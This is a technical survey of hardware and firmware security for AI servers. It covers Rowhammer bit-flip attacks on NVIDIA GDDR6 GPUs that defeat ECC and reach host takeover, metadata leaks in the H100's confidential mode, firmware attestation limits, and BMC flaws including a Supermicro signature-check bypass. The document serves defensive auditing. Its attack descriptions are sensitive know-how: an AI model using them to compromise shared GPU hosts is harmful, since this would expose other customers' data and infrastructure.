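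That assumption seemed safe because earlier attacks on the A6000 produced between 16 and 758 flips per gigabyte, but those figures depended as much on the quality of the attacks as on the weakness of the memory. Attackers use decoy rows to draw the memory's built-in defence away from the rows that cause flips, and earlier attacks on GPUs spent as much effort on the decoys as on those rows. Lin and colleagues found a way to concentrate on the rows that cause flips. They also found that the defence seems to act about once every 72 refresh intervals, whereas earlier work had assumed that it acted in every interval.

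With ECC off, the four workstation cards had between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte. In campaigns of equal length on the A6000, the GPUHammer method produced 22 flips and the new method produced 57,247. Across the four cards, there were 387 cases of two flips in the same 16 bytes and two cases of three. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the double flips and both of the triple flips.

The team could test with ECC enabled only on their own A6000, because the company that rented them the other cards did not let them enable it. The experiments therefore show a host takeover with ECC on for one card, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reported it for all four. In four banks of the A6000, hammering caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one that it silently miscorrected.

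Each uncorrectable error stops every program on the card until someone resets it. The errors came about once an hour, although TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* gives one reset every two hours. If a reset takes about 20 minutes, as it can on a cloud server, the card would be out of service almost 23% of the time. After nine errors in one bank, which took less than 18 hours, the card marked itself as defective and eligible for replacement. A malicious customer could therefore get a provider's working cards marked as defective, and a dishonest owner could claim a free replacement.

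ECC did not prevent a host takeover either. After the silent error, the attacker's program kept running, so the GPUBreach method worked with both ECC and the IOMMU on. After an uncorrectable error, programs kept running for about 10 milliseconds before the GPU stopped them, and they could use the corrupted page-table entry during that time. Of the 94 errors, 26 were in suitable positions. Using the corrupted entry also led to a host takeover, but only with the IOMMU off. Preparation took four days, and the attack took less than two minutes.

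So the only evidence that an attack could defeat ECC and the IOMMU together is a single three-bit error on one card. But the four banks searched held only about half a gigabyte of the A6000's 48 GB, and an attacker with more time could search the rest.

NVIDIA issued a new notice on 21 August 2026, four days before the paper appeared. According to OSG (2026), which pools computing for researchers, NVIDIA now recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, choosing data-centre products where more assurance is needed, and watching for memory errors and unexpected resets. No driver update fully fixes the problem, and the attack has no CVE, so a scanner that matches driver versions to known CVEs will not report it.

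Monitoring the GPU's count of corrected errors can reveal an attack, because hammering produces many correctable errors. But the GPU also counts a miscorrected three-bit error as a correction, so the most dangerous event looks like a successful repair. The counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

### Treating the GPU as an untrusted party

The list of places where the driver lacked checks is the most useful result for an auditor. Every buffer the GPU can write to is untrusted, even if only NVIDIA's firmware is supposed to write to it. The auditor can then trace each value in those buffers to dangerous operations, as they would for a request from the internet. The trace has to cover the released build, because the debug build may contain checks that the release lacks.

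The driver can't rely on checking a value in the shared buffer, because the GPU could change it before the driver uses it. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit had the same kind of flaw with files. In the GPUBreach paper, Lin and colleagues recommend that the driver first copy the data into memory the GPU cannot write, then check limits before using it. They also suggest keeping page tables away from users' data, which would make the tables much harder to corrupt.

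A GPU's host may hold credentials, other customers' containers and the drivers for other GPUs, and GPUBreach exposes all of them. Driver developers might object that an attacker who controls the GPU already has the weights and conversations on it, but that is a fair point only about a machine that runs one model for one customer.

In 2019, researchers showed with an attack called Thunderclap that a malicious device could take over a computer even with the IOMMU on. They used custom hardware attached to the machine, so the operator of a locked data centre could reasonably have ignored the risk, but Rowhammer removes the need for physical access.

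Fuzzing could cover this boundary as well. An emulated GPU like Moneta's already controls what the driver reads from the device, so a tester could make it send malformed messages and watch for memory errors. This would require neither Rowhammer flips nor a vulnerable card. Auditors who leave out the device's messages should say so in the scope, because readers may otherwise take a clean result to mean that the driver handles malformed messages safely.

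### Workstation cards and data-centre memory

The flips in all three papers occurred on workstation cards from NVIDIA's Ampere generation with GDDR6 memory. The GPUThor team also hammered one gigabyte of memory on each of several other cards, including an A10, an L4 and an RTX 4090, and found no flips. The A10 has the same GPU design as the A6000 and also uses GDDR6, so a card's specifications are not enough to tell whether it is vulnerable. The difference may come from the individual memory chips. The laboratory's A6000 had Samsung chips, but the team could not identify who made the chips in the rented cards.

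Most large models run on data-centre GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips in layers. None of the three papers reports a flip in HBM, but the tests covered only four banks of an A100, using the weaker 2025 method, and one gigabyte of an A30, using the GPUThor method. That is too little to show that HBM is safe. HBM is still DRAM, and GPUHammer cites tests on special equipment in which bits in HBM2 chips flipped after about 20,000 openings of a row, compared with at least 12,300 on the A6000. The A100's memory can also correct single errors internally, which may have hidden flips.

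Lin and colleagues argue that their host takeover would still work on the A100, because its ECC has the same weakness to three-bit errors. The takeover would depend on someone producing such errors in HBM. The A100 does handle uncorrectable errors better, because it can stop the program at fault and leave the others running.

GPUBreach does not work when several virtual GPUs take turns on one card, because a memory feature it needs is off. Multi-Instance GPU should prevent one customer from flipping another's bits, but the GPUBreach paper did not test whether page-table attacks work there.

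The driver also lacks these checks on cards without GDDR6 memory. GPUBreach found that the driver part of the attack worked across versions 545.23.08 to 580.95.05. It also worked on an L4 and a laptop RTX 3080 with simulated bit flips, and the paper lists no driver release that adds the checks. On a data-centre GPU, an attacker would need another way to write to the driver's buffers, such as a flaw in the GSP's firmware.

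## Studying closed GPU firmware from the outside

NVIDIA ships the GSP's firmware only as a compiled file, and neither Moneta nor StepStone could observe what ran inside it. An auditor can still infer what the firmware does by watching what enters and leaves the GPU and how long each exchange takes. Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and the Ohio State University, used this method, called black-box analysis, on NVIDIA's H100 and presented the results at the MLSys conference in 2026. They studied the card in its confidential computing mode, for which NVIDIA makes specific security promises that outsiders can check.

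### When the host is the attacker

Confidential computing protects a customer's data from the machine's owner while a program is processing it. Encryption in storage and on the network does not help at that stage, because the program has to decrypt the data first. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) uses the definition of the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body. That definition requires the computation to run in a hardware-enforced, isolated environment that can prove its state to the customer.

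On a rented server, this environment starts with a confidential virtual machine. Intel and AMD server processors can encrypt each such machine's memory with its own temporary key, which the hypervisor never receives. NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, is its first that can bring the GPU into the protected area. CUDA programs run there unchanged, although much of the software beneath them works differently.

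The container audits looked for ways a customer could attack the host. Here the attacker is the host's owner, or someone who has broken into the owner's systems. This attacker can tamper with traffic on PCIe (the connection between the CPU and the GPU), change the GPU's settings, try to install other firmware, and move the card to a different virtual machine. The threat model excludes opening the chip's package to tap the memory inside, which Gu and colleagues consider highly impractical.

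Because of that exclusion, the H100 does not encrypt its own memory. Instead, a firewall blocks outside access to a protected region that can cover about 90% of that memory. The GPU cannot read the customer's encrypted memory, so the two sides exchange data through a staging buffer in ordinary host memory that both can reach. The sender encrypts data before placing it there, and the receiver copies it out and decrypts it. The attacker can also read and change the staging buffer, so anything the software leaves there unencrypted is exposed.

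### Working inward from the open parts

The first version of *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) lists three obstacles: NVIDIA has published few detailed specifications, most of the components are closed, and the system is complicated. The complexity makes even the open parts hard to follow. In one part of the driver, the team had to rearrange several phases of nested calls into a single timeline to make sense of the sequence of events.

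Gu and colleagues summarise their approach as "Infer the unknown from the known". The known parts were NVIDIA's open kernel modules, its open nvtrust tools, and OpenSSL, an open-source encryption library that CUDA uses. The kernel modules and OpenSSL run inside the customer's virtual machine, where the researchers could change them.

The researchers added code to the kernel modules to record the driver's messages to the GPU, the replies and the time each exchange took. Commands to the GSP appear in such a log only as numbers, so the team used the codes for 1,588 commands in NVIDIA's development kit to replace the numbers with names. To study error handling, they wrote a CUDA program that deliberately accessed memory it should not touch. They also read the staging buffer from the hypervisor to learn what a hostile host would see.

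CUDA's own driver is closed, so researchers studied it through its calls to OpenSSL. They loaded a modified copy of the library ahead of the normal one, so that every call CUDA made to encrypt or check data passed through their code. This revealed the keys CUDA used, which they matched with keys the open kernel driver had created.

The team also used patents and other NVIDIA publications, which are weaker evidence than these recordings. A recording shows what the driver did in one run, while a patent describes a design NVIDIA wanted to protect, and the finished chip may differ from that design.

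### What the parts of the GPU do

Four components inside the GPU carry out most of the work of the confidential mode:

| Component | Role that Gu and colleagues infer | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | Starts early and checks NVIDIA's signatures on the GSP's firmware | Most of its internal design |
| GSP | Manages the GPU's resources and agrees encryption keys with the kernel driver | How it checks and starts SEC2 |
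| SEC2 | Decrypts data, checks signed commands and wipes freed memory | How it receives its firmware, and why it cannot encrypt |
| Copy engines | Move data in and out, encrypting it on the way out and decrypting it on the way in | How the closed CUDA driver uses them in detail |

NVIDIA's patents name SEC2 as the processor that handles the switch into protected mode, but an NVIDIA talk names the FSP, and the question is unresolved. The same sources also differ on which processor produces the attestation report, the signed statement of the device's firmware and settings. Gu and colleagues argue that the difference has no security implications, since the customer has to trust both processors anyway. That is reasonable for a customer, but an auditor looking for a flaw in the mode switch would not know which processor's firmware to examine.

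The account of the encryption keys is better supported because the open driver creates them. When the GPU starts, the driver and the GSP agree on a shared secret and derive 44 keys from it. Six protect traffic with the GSP, and six protect data and commands sent to SEC2. The other 32 are divided equally among the eight copy engines. Each engine has separate keys for the kernel and ordinary programs, with one key for each direction. CUDA therefore holds different keys from those that protect the kernel driver's messages.

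### Scanning the registers

A GPU has control registers, small storage locations that hold its settings and status. The host can normally read and change them through a 16 MB range of addresses. In confidential mode, the firewall should hide most of them, but NVIDIA does not publish a list of the registers or their functions.

Gu and colleagues therefore read the entire 16 MB range on two H100s, one in normal mode and one in confidential mode. They read four bytes at a time, so each scan took 4,194,304 reads.

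| Result of the read | Normal mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 locations) |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The firewall evidently works by either of two measures. The better one is the number of locations with a non-zero value, which fell from about 333,000 to 1,042, or by 99.7%. In their slides, Gu and colleagues instead report that 99.78% of control registers were hidden, but that figure is the share of reads that returned zero. Many of those addresses may have had no register behind them, since 92% of the reads already returned zero or an error in normal mode.

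Returning zero also prevents an observer from telling a hidden register from an empty address, which makes the scan less informative for auditors as much as for attackers.

Only a limited number of registers appear in NVIDIA's open code, so the meaning of most of the 1,042 remaining values is unknown. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the management paths left open in confidential mode reveal only anonymous information about the card's health. Outsiders can't check this claim against the scan without a list of the registers. Gu and colleagues ask NVIDIA to explain what the exposed registers do and why they must stay accessible.

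The scan only read the registers, so it does not show whether some that return zero would still accept a write. It also captured the values at only one time, and a value that looked harmless then may change with the customer's work. Repeating the scan while a test program ran different models would show which values change and so deserve attention first.

### Six paths between the CPU and the GPU

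The study then follows six kinds of traffic across the PCIe connection. The team could see how the software protected five of them, and all five left some information exposed.

**Commands to the GSP.** The kernel driver and the GSP exchange commands and replies through two queues in the staging buffer. The sender encrypts each message's contents but leaves its header readable, including a sequence number and the number of elements in the message. The host can also read the queues' read and write positions and a table of the addresses of all the pages involved. For messages with more than one element, the count identifies the type of command with high accuracy. A hostile host can therefore follow some of what the driver asks the GPU to do, but not the details.

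Gu and colleagues also argue that the host could change the queue positions to reorder, repeat or drop commands, but they do not describe trying it. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, both ends of an encrypted channel count their messages, so a repeated message fails to decrypt. If the GSP's queues work this way, tampering would probably stop the driver before the GPU ran a command twice. Stopping the driver is a denial of service, which the threat model excludes because the owner can always turn the machine off.

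The study examines what the number of elements in a GSP message reveals, but not how the driver handles a false number, so that needs a separate test. GPUBreach exploited a kernel driver that used this number without checking it. In confidential mode, the driver runs in the customer's virtual machine and reads the number from memory that the host can change.

**Memory transfers with the GSP.** The driver also exchanges small blocks of memory with the GSP. Both sides encrypt them, but the timing of the transfers still leaks some information about their size. Gu and colleagues recorded all 4,394 transfers during the life of one virtual machine, 453 reads and 3,941 writes. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time, because sending the command took longer than moving the data, but transfers of 4,096 bytes took clearly longer.

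An observer could therefore tell large transfers from small ones. This leak is modest, and the experiment recovered no user data from it. The team recommends making all these operations take the same time or adding random delays. The measurements came from the modified driver, so the difference might be less clear to a host watching from outside.

**Memory faults.** When a program accesses an address the GPU cannot use, the GPU records a fault for the driver. In normal mode, it writes the record to a buffer that the driver can read directly. In confidential mode, that buffer lies in the protected region, so the GSP encrypts each record, copies it to the staging buffer and notifies the driver. Before decrypting the record, the driver checks that nobody has altered it.

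The host can still count faults, because the GSP updates a position marker each time it adds a fault record, and NVIDIA exposes this marker through one of the registers that the firewall leaves open. Gu and colleagues consider the risk low because faults are rare. That is true of programs that copy their data to the GPU explicitly, but a program that relies on the driver to move memory pages on demand produces faults in normal operation, so the count would reveal more about it.

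**Memory management.** NVIDIA's shared memory driver, nvidia-uvm.ko, gives the GPU work such as moving pages and updating page tables. Much like CUDA, it submits this work using command buffers, a queue and a counter. In confidential mode, the queues have to be in the protected region, which the driver can't write to. At start-up, the driver therefore places signed set-up commands in the staging buffer, and SEC2 checks the signatures and builds 16 pairs of channels inside the protected region.

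One channel in each pair decrypts and launches the next batch of commands, and the other resets the first channel for the following batch. From then on, the driver only needs to place encrypted batches in the staging buffer.

The weak point is SEC2's own queue. Its entries, counter and completion signals stay in the staging buffer without encryption or signatures. A host could alter them to point SEC2 at a different batch of commands, but SEC2 would still reject any without a valid signature. Gu and colleagues therefore see some loss of confidentiality and a partial loss of integrity, and recommend encrypting these fields.

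The GPU overwrites memory with zeros when a program releases it, so that nobody can recover the old data. A copy engine normally does this, but in confidential mode SEC2 does it instead because it can check signed commands. The driver splits a large block into smaller pieces and signs the commands for each one. The host can't forge the commands, but it can read them and see when the driver frees memory.

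SEC2 can decrypt but not encrypt, so the signals it sends when it finishes are also unprotected, and the host could change them. In principle, a false signal might lead the driver to treat memory as clean before SEC2 had wiped it, though the study does not include such a test.

Earlier versions of the driver signed the wiping commands with a key they also used for other work. Later versions have a dedicated signing key and a dedicated encryption key, but the encryption key is unused. Gu and colleagues infer that NVIDIA may intend to encrypt these commands in a future release. The unused key is only a hint, found by comparing driver versions.

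The CUDA path matters most for a served model because it carries the weights, the users' prompts and the answers. It also carries the GPU code, the arguments of each GPU function, the settings for each launch and the command queues. Gu and colleagues rate its protection as unknown. CUDA fetches its keys from the kernel driver at the start and then does nearly everything inside NVIDIA's closed user-mode driver, so the modified kernel modules record little of what it does.

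The team saw CUDA retrieve keys for SEC2 and for the copy engines. They concluded that bulk data must travel encrypted through the copy engines, because a GPU in this mode has no other safe way to receive it. For the launch settings and the queues, they describe what NVIDIA would have to protect. They say this part is speculation, so the rating does not mean that they found a weakness.

*The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) supports the conclusion about bulk data with measurements of transfers on newer NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode. When Yin and Wang stopped OpenSSL from using the CPU's encryption instructions, the combined transfer speed in both directions fell from 40.4 to 5.5 GB a second, which shows that the CPU encrypts or decrypts this data as it moves. The result does not show whether CUDA also protects the launch settings and queues.

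A researcher who controls the host could test some of this more directly by running a CUDA program that passes recognisable values as function arguments, then searching the staging buffer for them. Finding the values would prove a leak, but a failed search would be weaker evidence that there is none, because the driver might store them in another form.

Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the staging buffer "contains only encrypted data". Gu and colleagues found that headers, queue positions and completion signals were readable, which contradicts this statement unless "data" means only message contents. An operator who reads the statement literally would expect more protection than the H100 provided.

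### What the study leaves open

Apart from the deliberate memory faults, the traffic in the study came from NVIDIA's own driver working as intended. The findings therefore describe how the firmware responds to ordinary messages but not how it handles malformed ones. The GSP's code could contain a memory-safety error that had no effect on the logs.

They do show where a hostile host could most easily reach such an error. The host can't write valid encrypted commands without the keys, but it can change the headers and queue positions that the GSP reads before it decrypts anything. It can do the same to SEC2's queue. Fuzzing could start with those fields. As with StepStone, the tester would see little more than crashes and error codes.

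In principle, auditors could also disassemble the GSP's main firmware or compare its releases, as LevelBlue did with the Windows driver, because NVIDIA's driver package installs that firmware as an ordinary file. Gu and colleagues did not do this, and anyone who tries may face the same ban on reverse engineering that Zou and colleagues cited for the CUDA libraries. SEC2's firmware is even less accessible, since outsiders don't know how it reaches the chip or how NVIDIA updates it.

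The results also apply only to the versions tested. The change in the wiping keys shows that a new driver can alter one of the six paths on the same hardware. The register scan would also need repeating after a firmware update, because nobody outside NVIDIA knows which code decides what stays visible.

Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team. The paper does not mention a response or any fixes, so operators can't tell from it whether NVIDIA considers the exposed metadata a flaw or an acceptable limit of the design.

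### Confidential mode on newer GPUs

Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, kept much of the same design at first. NVIDIA (2025) listed confidential modes for the Blackwell B200 and RTX PRO 6000 in its August release notes, and both modes still used a staging buffer. According to Gu and colleagues, both Hopper and Blackwell also used one with driver version 590. The exposed metadata could therefore exist on Blackwell too, but confirming this would require repeating the memory dumps.

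Yin and Wang, who work at the confidential computing company Phala, studied Blackwell GPUs by measuring their speed. On a B300, a large data-centre GPU, matrix multiplication in confidential mode ran at 99.8% of its normal speed. The speed of copying data to the GPU through one CUDA program fell from 55.5 to 11.3 GB a second. An older H200 showed the same pattern.

This fits Gu and colleagues' account of the H100, in which work inside the GPU has almost no overhead because the memory there is not encrypted, while encryption and copying slow each transfer to or from the CPU. Most of the B300 figures come from single runs during limited access to the hardware, so they are enough to support a fivefold difference but not a precise percentage.

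Yin and Wang also found a new gap when a customer rents several GPUs in one server. On Hopper, one customer had to take all eight GPUs, and traffic between them was unencrypted. The B300 lets several customers share a server, with GPUs assigned in groups of one, two, four or eight. The host runs software called the Fabric Manager, which programs the switches that connect the GPUs.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the links between GPUs, and the rest of the path that weights and prompts take, as encrypted in this mode. In Yin and Wang's tests, the driver in a two-GPU group also reported that link encryption was on. But the customer cannot verify which Fabric Manager program set up the group, or where the switches are configured to send its traffic. Encryption should limit the damage from a wrong route, but the customer still relies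 on a program controlled by the party that confidential computing treats as hostile.

The protected area is also growing. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single security domain for the Vera Rubin NVL72 system that covers 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections between them. Each part adds to the trusted computing base, and much of the code running on them is closed.

NVIDIA, Intel and AMD also plan to let the GPU read a confidential virtual machine's memory directly over an encrypted PCIe link. Linux added initial support for this in version 6.19, in February 2026. Without a staging buffer, the host could no longer read most of the metadata that Gu and colleagues found. Auditors couldn't read it either, and would depend more on the open kernel driver to see what passes between the CPU and the GPU.

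## Signed firmware, attestation and server management controllers

A customer who runs a model on an H100 in confidential mode has to trust firmware that outsiders cannot read. Signatures let the GPU reject code that NVIDIA did not approve, and attestation gives the customer a signed report of the firmware and settings in use. Both concern where the code came from, but neither can show that it is free of flaws, because a vendor can sign flawed code. For example, the Instinct firmware that failed to clean up registers between virtual machines was an official AMD release.

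Finding flaws in firmware takes separate work from signing and attesting it. Google's Android Red Team and the chip designer Arm tested the firmware of Mali GPUs with fuzzing, manual analysis and formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check code against a specification (Google, 2024). Google notes that firmware runs on small processors that may lack the resources for common defences such as address randomisation. Applications can also often reach the firmware through the kernel driver, so it is sometimes an easier target than the driver itself.

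### How an H100 checks its own firmware

To sign a firmware file, a vendor computes the file's hash, a short value that changes if any part of the file changes, and signs the hash with a private key. A device that holds the matching public key can confirm that the vendor signed exactly this file. Secure boot repeats the check at every stage of start-up, with verified code checking the next piece before running it. The chain must start with something an attacker cannot replace, called the root of trust.

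Gu and colleagues take the H100's boot order from a post by an NVIDIA engineer on the company's developer forum. A separate Microchip controller boots first on boards that have one, followed by the FSP, the GSP and SEC2. The Microchip controller and permanent code inside the FSP both verify the FSP's firmware.

The GSP's firmware is more exposed because it arrives from outside the GPU. The kernel driver places two images, a small loader and the main program, in memory that a hostile host could change. It then sends the FSP the loader's address, along with hashes, public keys and signatures. The FSP copies the loader, then verifies the copy. If it verified the original before copying it, an attacker could swap the image in between. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit had a similar flaw in how it handled files. The loader then copies the main program into GPU memory, verifies it and starts it.

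Outsiders can read the driver's half of this exchange in its source code. The code for the GPU's own checks is not public, though an auditor could test them by altering an image and seeing whether the GPU still starts. The handover from the GSP to SEC2 happens entirely inside the chip. Based on the driver's code, SEC2 appears able to start the GSP on Blackwell GPUs, so an auditor cannot assume that the order is the same in every generation.

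### Five certificates and 64 measurements

A remote customer cannot see whether these checks took place, so the GPU also has to prove its state. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique device identity key into each GPU. At start-up, the GPU combines this secret key with hashes of specific firmware to derive an attestation key, so changing that firmware changes the attestation key. The GPU then uses the attestation key to sign the report on its state.

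The customer's verifier, a program inside the confidential virtual machine, must first establish that the key belongs to a real NVIDIA GPU. It collects five certificates, which are signed statements about who holds a key. The GPU supplies the attestation certificate and the device identity certificate, and the kernel driver supplies the provisioner, model and root certificates. The verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false root along with other false certificates. It then checks the signatures and queries an online NVIDIA service to check whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

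The verifier next requests the report, which contains 64 measurement records. Each record holds the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. Another block gives the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the card. The verifier uses these versions to download NVIDIA's reference files, which list the permitted hashes and have their own certificate chains. Any mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state. If everything matches, the customer can switch the GPU to its ready state and start work.

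| Claim | What the customer can check | What rests on NVIDIA's word |
|---|---|---|
| The device is a genuine NVIDIA GPU | Its certificates lead to NVIDIA's root, and NVIDIA has not revoked them | The factory kept the device key secret |
| The firmware is an official release | Its hashes match a signed reference file | Nobody else can use the signing keys, and the file describes the build NVIDIA intended |
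| The firmware is free of flaws | Nothing in the report | The quality of the closed code |

NVIDIA's attestation procedure protects the customer well against a cloud provider that installs its own firmware. It offers little protection against an error at NVIDIA or the theft of its keys, since NVIDIA issues the certificates and runs the revocation and reference services. A matching hash shows that the installed firmware is identical to the reference copy, but not what the code does. If NVIDIA published the source and a way to reproduce the build exactly, outsiders could compile the firmware and compare the hashes.

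The verifier fetches reference values for whichever versions the GPU reports, so an old release with a known flaw could match its own reference file unless NVIDIA had revoked the file or the customer required a minimum version. A hash describes an image, not everything that happens while it runs, so an attacker who exploited a memory error in the running firmware could leave every measurement in the report unchanged.

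### Mali GPUs, where the kernel loads the firmware

Arm's Mali GPUs contain a microcontroller that schedules work and allocates resources. The operating system's kernel loads the microcontroller's firmware at start-up, usually from an ordinary folder. *MOLE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested what would happen if the kernel loaded modified firmware instead. This firmware wrote a recognisable number into normal memory when the controller reset, which showed that nothing had verified the code. It could also write into memory that was supposed to be protected from the rest of the system. In a last test, it ran malicious code whenever a program submitted a task.

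The attack defeats several research designs, including StrongBox, MyTEE and CAGE, that protect GPU data on Arm devices from a compromised operating system. These designs keep the trusted code small by leaving most of the GPU's software outside it. Data stays encrypted while it passes through the untrusted driver, and hardware rules protect the memory that holds it after decryption. The designs depend on data always being either encrypted or protected by these rules. But the microcontroller can read the protected memory, so malicious firmware running on it can read the data once it is decrypted.

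*FAARM* (Hasan, 2025) reports a leak rate of over 40 MB a second. The firmware can also change an AI model's results, for example by flipping a classification, while the device appears to work normally. The attacker must already control the kernel. On an ordinary phone, that control already gives access to most data, so the attack matters mainly where a protected environment is supposed to keep the kernel out. The attack does not carry over directly to NVIDIA's GPUs, which verify their firmware, or to AMD's scheduler, for which AMD does not allow modified firmware.

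Lu and colleagues also found that some device makers publish the closed Mali firmware on GitHub, where a developer could mistake a malicious account for the official one. Arm replied that it would soon provide checksums for images available outside its partner channel. The chip makers Rockchip and MediaTek disagreed about who was responsible: Rockchip thought users should recognise an authoritative source, while MediaTek thought Arm should provide a way to verify the files. A checksum helps a developer check a download, but it does not stop a compromised kernel from loading a different file later.

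FAARM would put the check in the secure monitor, the most privileged software on an Arm processor, which the kernel cannot normally change. The vendor would ship each firmware file with a version number and a signature. The monitor would verify the signature, reject versions that are too old, write the firmware into the controller's memory and lock that memory. Doing all of this in the monitor removes the chance to alter the firmware between the check and its use.

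In Hasan's tests, FAARM rejected tampered firmware and older versions in all 50 attempts of each kind, and verification took 1.34 milliseconds on average. But the tests ran in a software emulation on Google Colab, with no Mali GPU or real secure monitor, and the emulation stored the version counter in an ordinary file. The results support the logic of the checks but not their speed or strength on a device. The published rule also accepts only versions newer than the last one accepted. Taken literally, that rule would make a device reject its current firmware the next time it started, so a real implementation would also have to accept an equal version.

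Lu and colleagues note that the firmware-related code runs to about 60,000 lines, compared with 5,000 for a typical small design of this kind. Bringing it into the trusted part would defeat the purpose of keeping that part small. Checking one signature over a finished file should need much less code, but FAARM's emulation does not show how much a real Mali driver would have to change.

Verified firmware can still use unverified data. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-45198* describes GPU firmware that read a pointer from memory controlled by the ordinary operating system and used it when saving or retrieving its own internal data. The flaw, which scores 7.8, could let an attacker who controls the kernel change the pointer and corrupt that data. Checking the firmware's signature would not reveal the attack because the firmware's code stays the same.

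### The computer that manages the server

A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer on a server's main board that lets administrators switch the server on and off, view its screen, install firmware and choose what it boots. It has its own processor, memory, storage and network access. It starts before the server's main processors and keeps running when they are off, as long as the server has mains power (Moore, 2026, *Lights Out*). Reinstalling the server's operating system does not change the BMC's storage. In 2021 researchers described iLOBleed, malware in HPE's controllers that pretended to install upgrades while staying in place.

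This risk also applies to servers rented whole to one customer. On several products, a server's administrator can manage its BMC through an internal channel without a BMC password. A customer could use that channel to leave code behind for the next customer. Moore reports that providers disable the channel for this reason.

American Megatrends (AMI) supplies its MegaRAC firmware for BMCs to many server makers. *BMC&C* (2022), by the firmware security company Eclypsium, lists AMD, Asus, Dell EMC and Gigabyte among those known to have used it. Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* (2025) disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw that lets an attacker log in to MegaRAC remotely without a password. According to the security company Greenbone, the web management interface decided whether to grant access based on the caller's network address,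 which the caller could fake. The flaw scores 10.0 under version 4 of CVSS.

Verifying the signature would not have helped, because the flaw was in AMI's genuine firmware. SecurityWeek noted that it resembled a flaw Eclypsium had disclosed in 2023, and it was unclear whether AMI's earlier patch had been incomplete. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* records that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 25 June 2025 and set a deadline of 16 July for action. It was the first BMC flaw on the list, according to Moore. The listing means that attackers had used the flaw, but it does not include the number of victims or show whether any ran AI servers.

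Some weaknesses come from the standard that the firmware implements. IPMI, an older protocol for managing servers, requires a controller to answer a login attempt with a value derived from the account's password before the caller has authenticated. An attacker can record this value and test passwords against it offline, where no lockout applies. Moore found 40,634 machines on the internet that answered IPMI requests, and 59% of them returned such a value. Official updates cannot remove the weakness because it is part of the specification.

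### Supermicro's signature check

Baseboard management controllers (BMCs) check signatures on updates, but an attacker can get past the check without breaking the cryptography. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) examined how Supermicro's controllers validated a new firmware file. The controller took the public key from its current firmware and the signature from the new file. It then read a table in the new file that listed the file's regions and, on some boards, which of them were signed. It computed a hash over the signed regions and checked it against the signature.

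Supermicro's baseboard management controller (BMC) used a table in the unverified firmware file to decide which parts of the file to verify. An attacker with administrative access to the BMC could move the original signed content to an unused area, change the table to point there, and put other code where the controller would run it. The hash would still match because the signed content was intact. NVIDIA's offensive security team found the flaw, and Supermicro released a fix in January 2025.

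That fix restricted where regions could be and which could count as signed. The controller still searched the file for the table, so Ivanov and his colleagues at Binarly could place their own table ahead of the real one. They found the same weakness in a second version of the check, on a board whose maker advertised a hardware root of trust. At start-up, that board verified only the bootloader, the first program to run, so it accepted an altered operating-system kernel.

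Supermicro's second set of fixes tied the table to a fixed position, but on one of the two boards it removed the earlier restrictions. Binarly bypassed the new checks on both boards. The third set, in January 2026, ensures that the signature covers the table the controller reads. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) reviews the new code and concludes that it blocks this kind of attack, more than a year after the first disclosure.

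Ivanov had two remaining concerns. First, Supermicro still signs with the same keys, so the old, vulnerable images still have valid signatures, and only the new position checks prevent an administrator from reinstalling them. Second, on the board with the root of trust, the added checks run in the BMC's ordinary operating system instead of the isolated environment that held the original check, so an attacker who already has full rights on the BMC might be able to bypass them.

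Moore found other weak checks in 2026. One vendor's controller computed a simple checksum when restoring a saved configuration and then discarded the result. Another read its public key from a file that a user could replace. Checking a signature also requires code that reads an unverified file, and that code can have errors. Supermicro fixed two buffer overflows of this kind in January 2025.

Moore describes a similar problem inside the server, where the BMC queries components such as the GPU, network card and power supply for descriptions and relies on the lengths they report. In GPUBreach, the kernel driver likewise relied on the lengths in the GPU's messages. A compromised GPU might therefore be able to attack the BMC as well as the host, although Moore does not report a case that began with a GPU.

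### From a firmware file to a confirmed flaw

An auditor can usually download a firmware image from the vendor's support site as an update. If not, the auditor can copy it from a device. NVIDIA's security team studied AMI's MegaRAC firmware from a device image, without source code, and presented its results at DEF CON in *Breaking BMC* (2023). The team also found old update files on an unencrypted disk in the server, which gave it the original firmware.

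The next step is to unpack the image. Many BMC images contain a bootloader, a Linux kernel and a file system with ordinary programs, which an auditor can extract with standard tools. Moore collected 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors and recovered complete file systems for 33 of the vendors without secret keys.

Some images are much harder to read, such as the firmware for HPE's iLO controllers, which is a single 24 MB file for a specialised operating system, with no file system inside. Ghidra's standard loader treated every part of the image as memory without contents, and the analysis produced about 672 functions that did not exist. Moore rebuilt the layout from a table in the image that gave each part's true address, and Ghidra could then decompile the code.

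Auditors then look for dangerous operations on outside input, as they would in a serving framework. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 vulnerabilities and nine working exploits from this kind of review. One login function compared usernames a character at a time and stopped at the first difference, so the response time revealed how much of a guess was right. Another copied unchecked input into a fixed-size buffer before login, and the resulting overflow was easy to exploit because the firmware had no address randomisation or other standard protection against memory errors.

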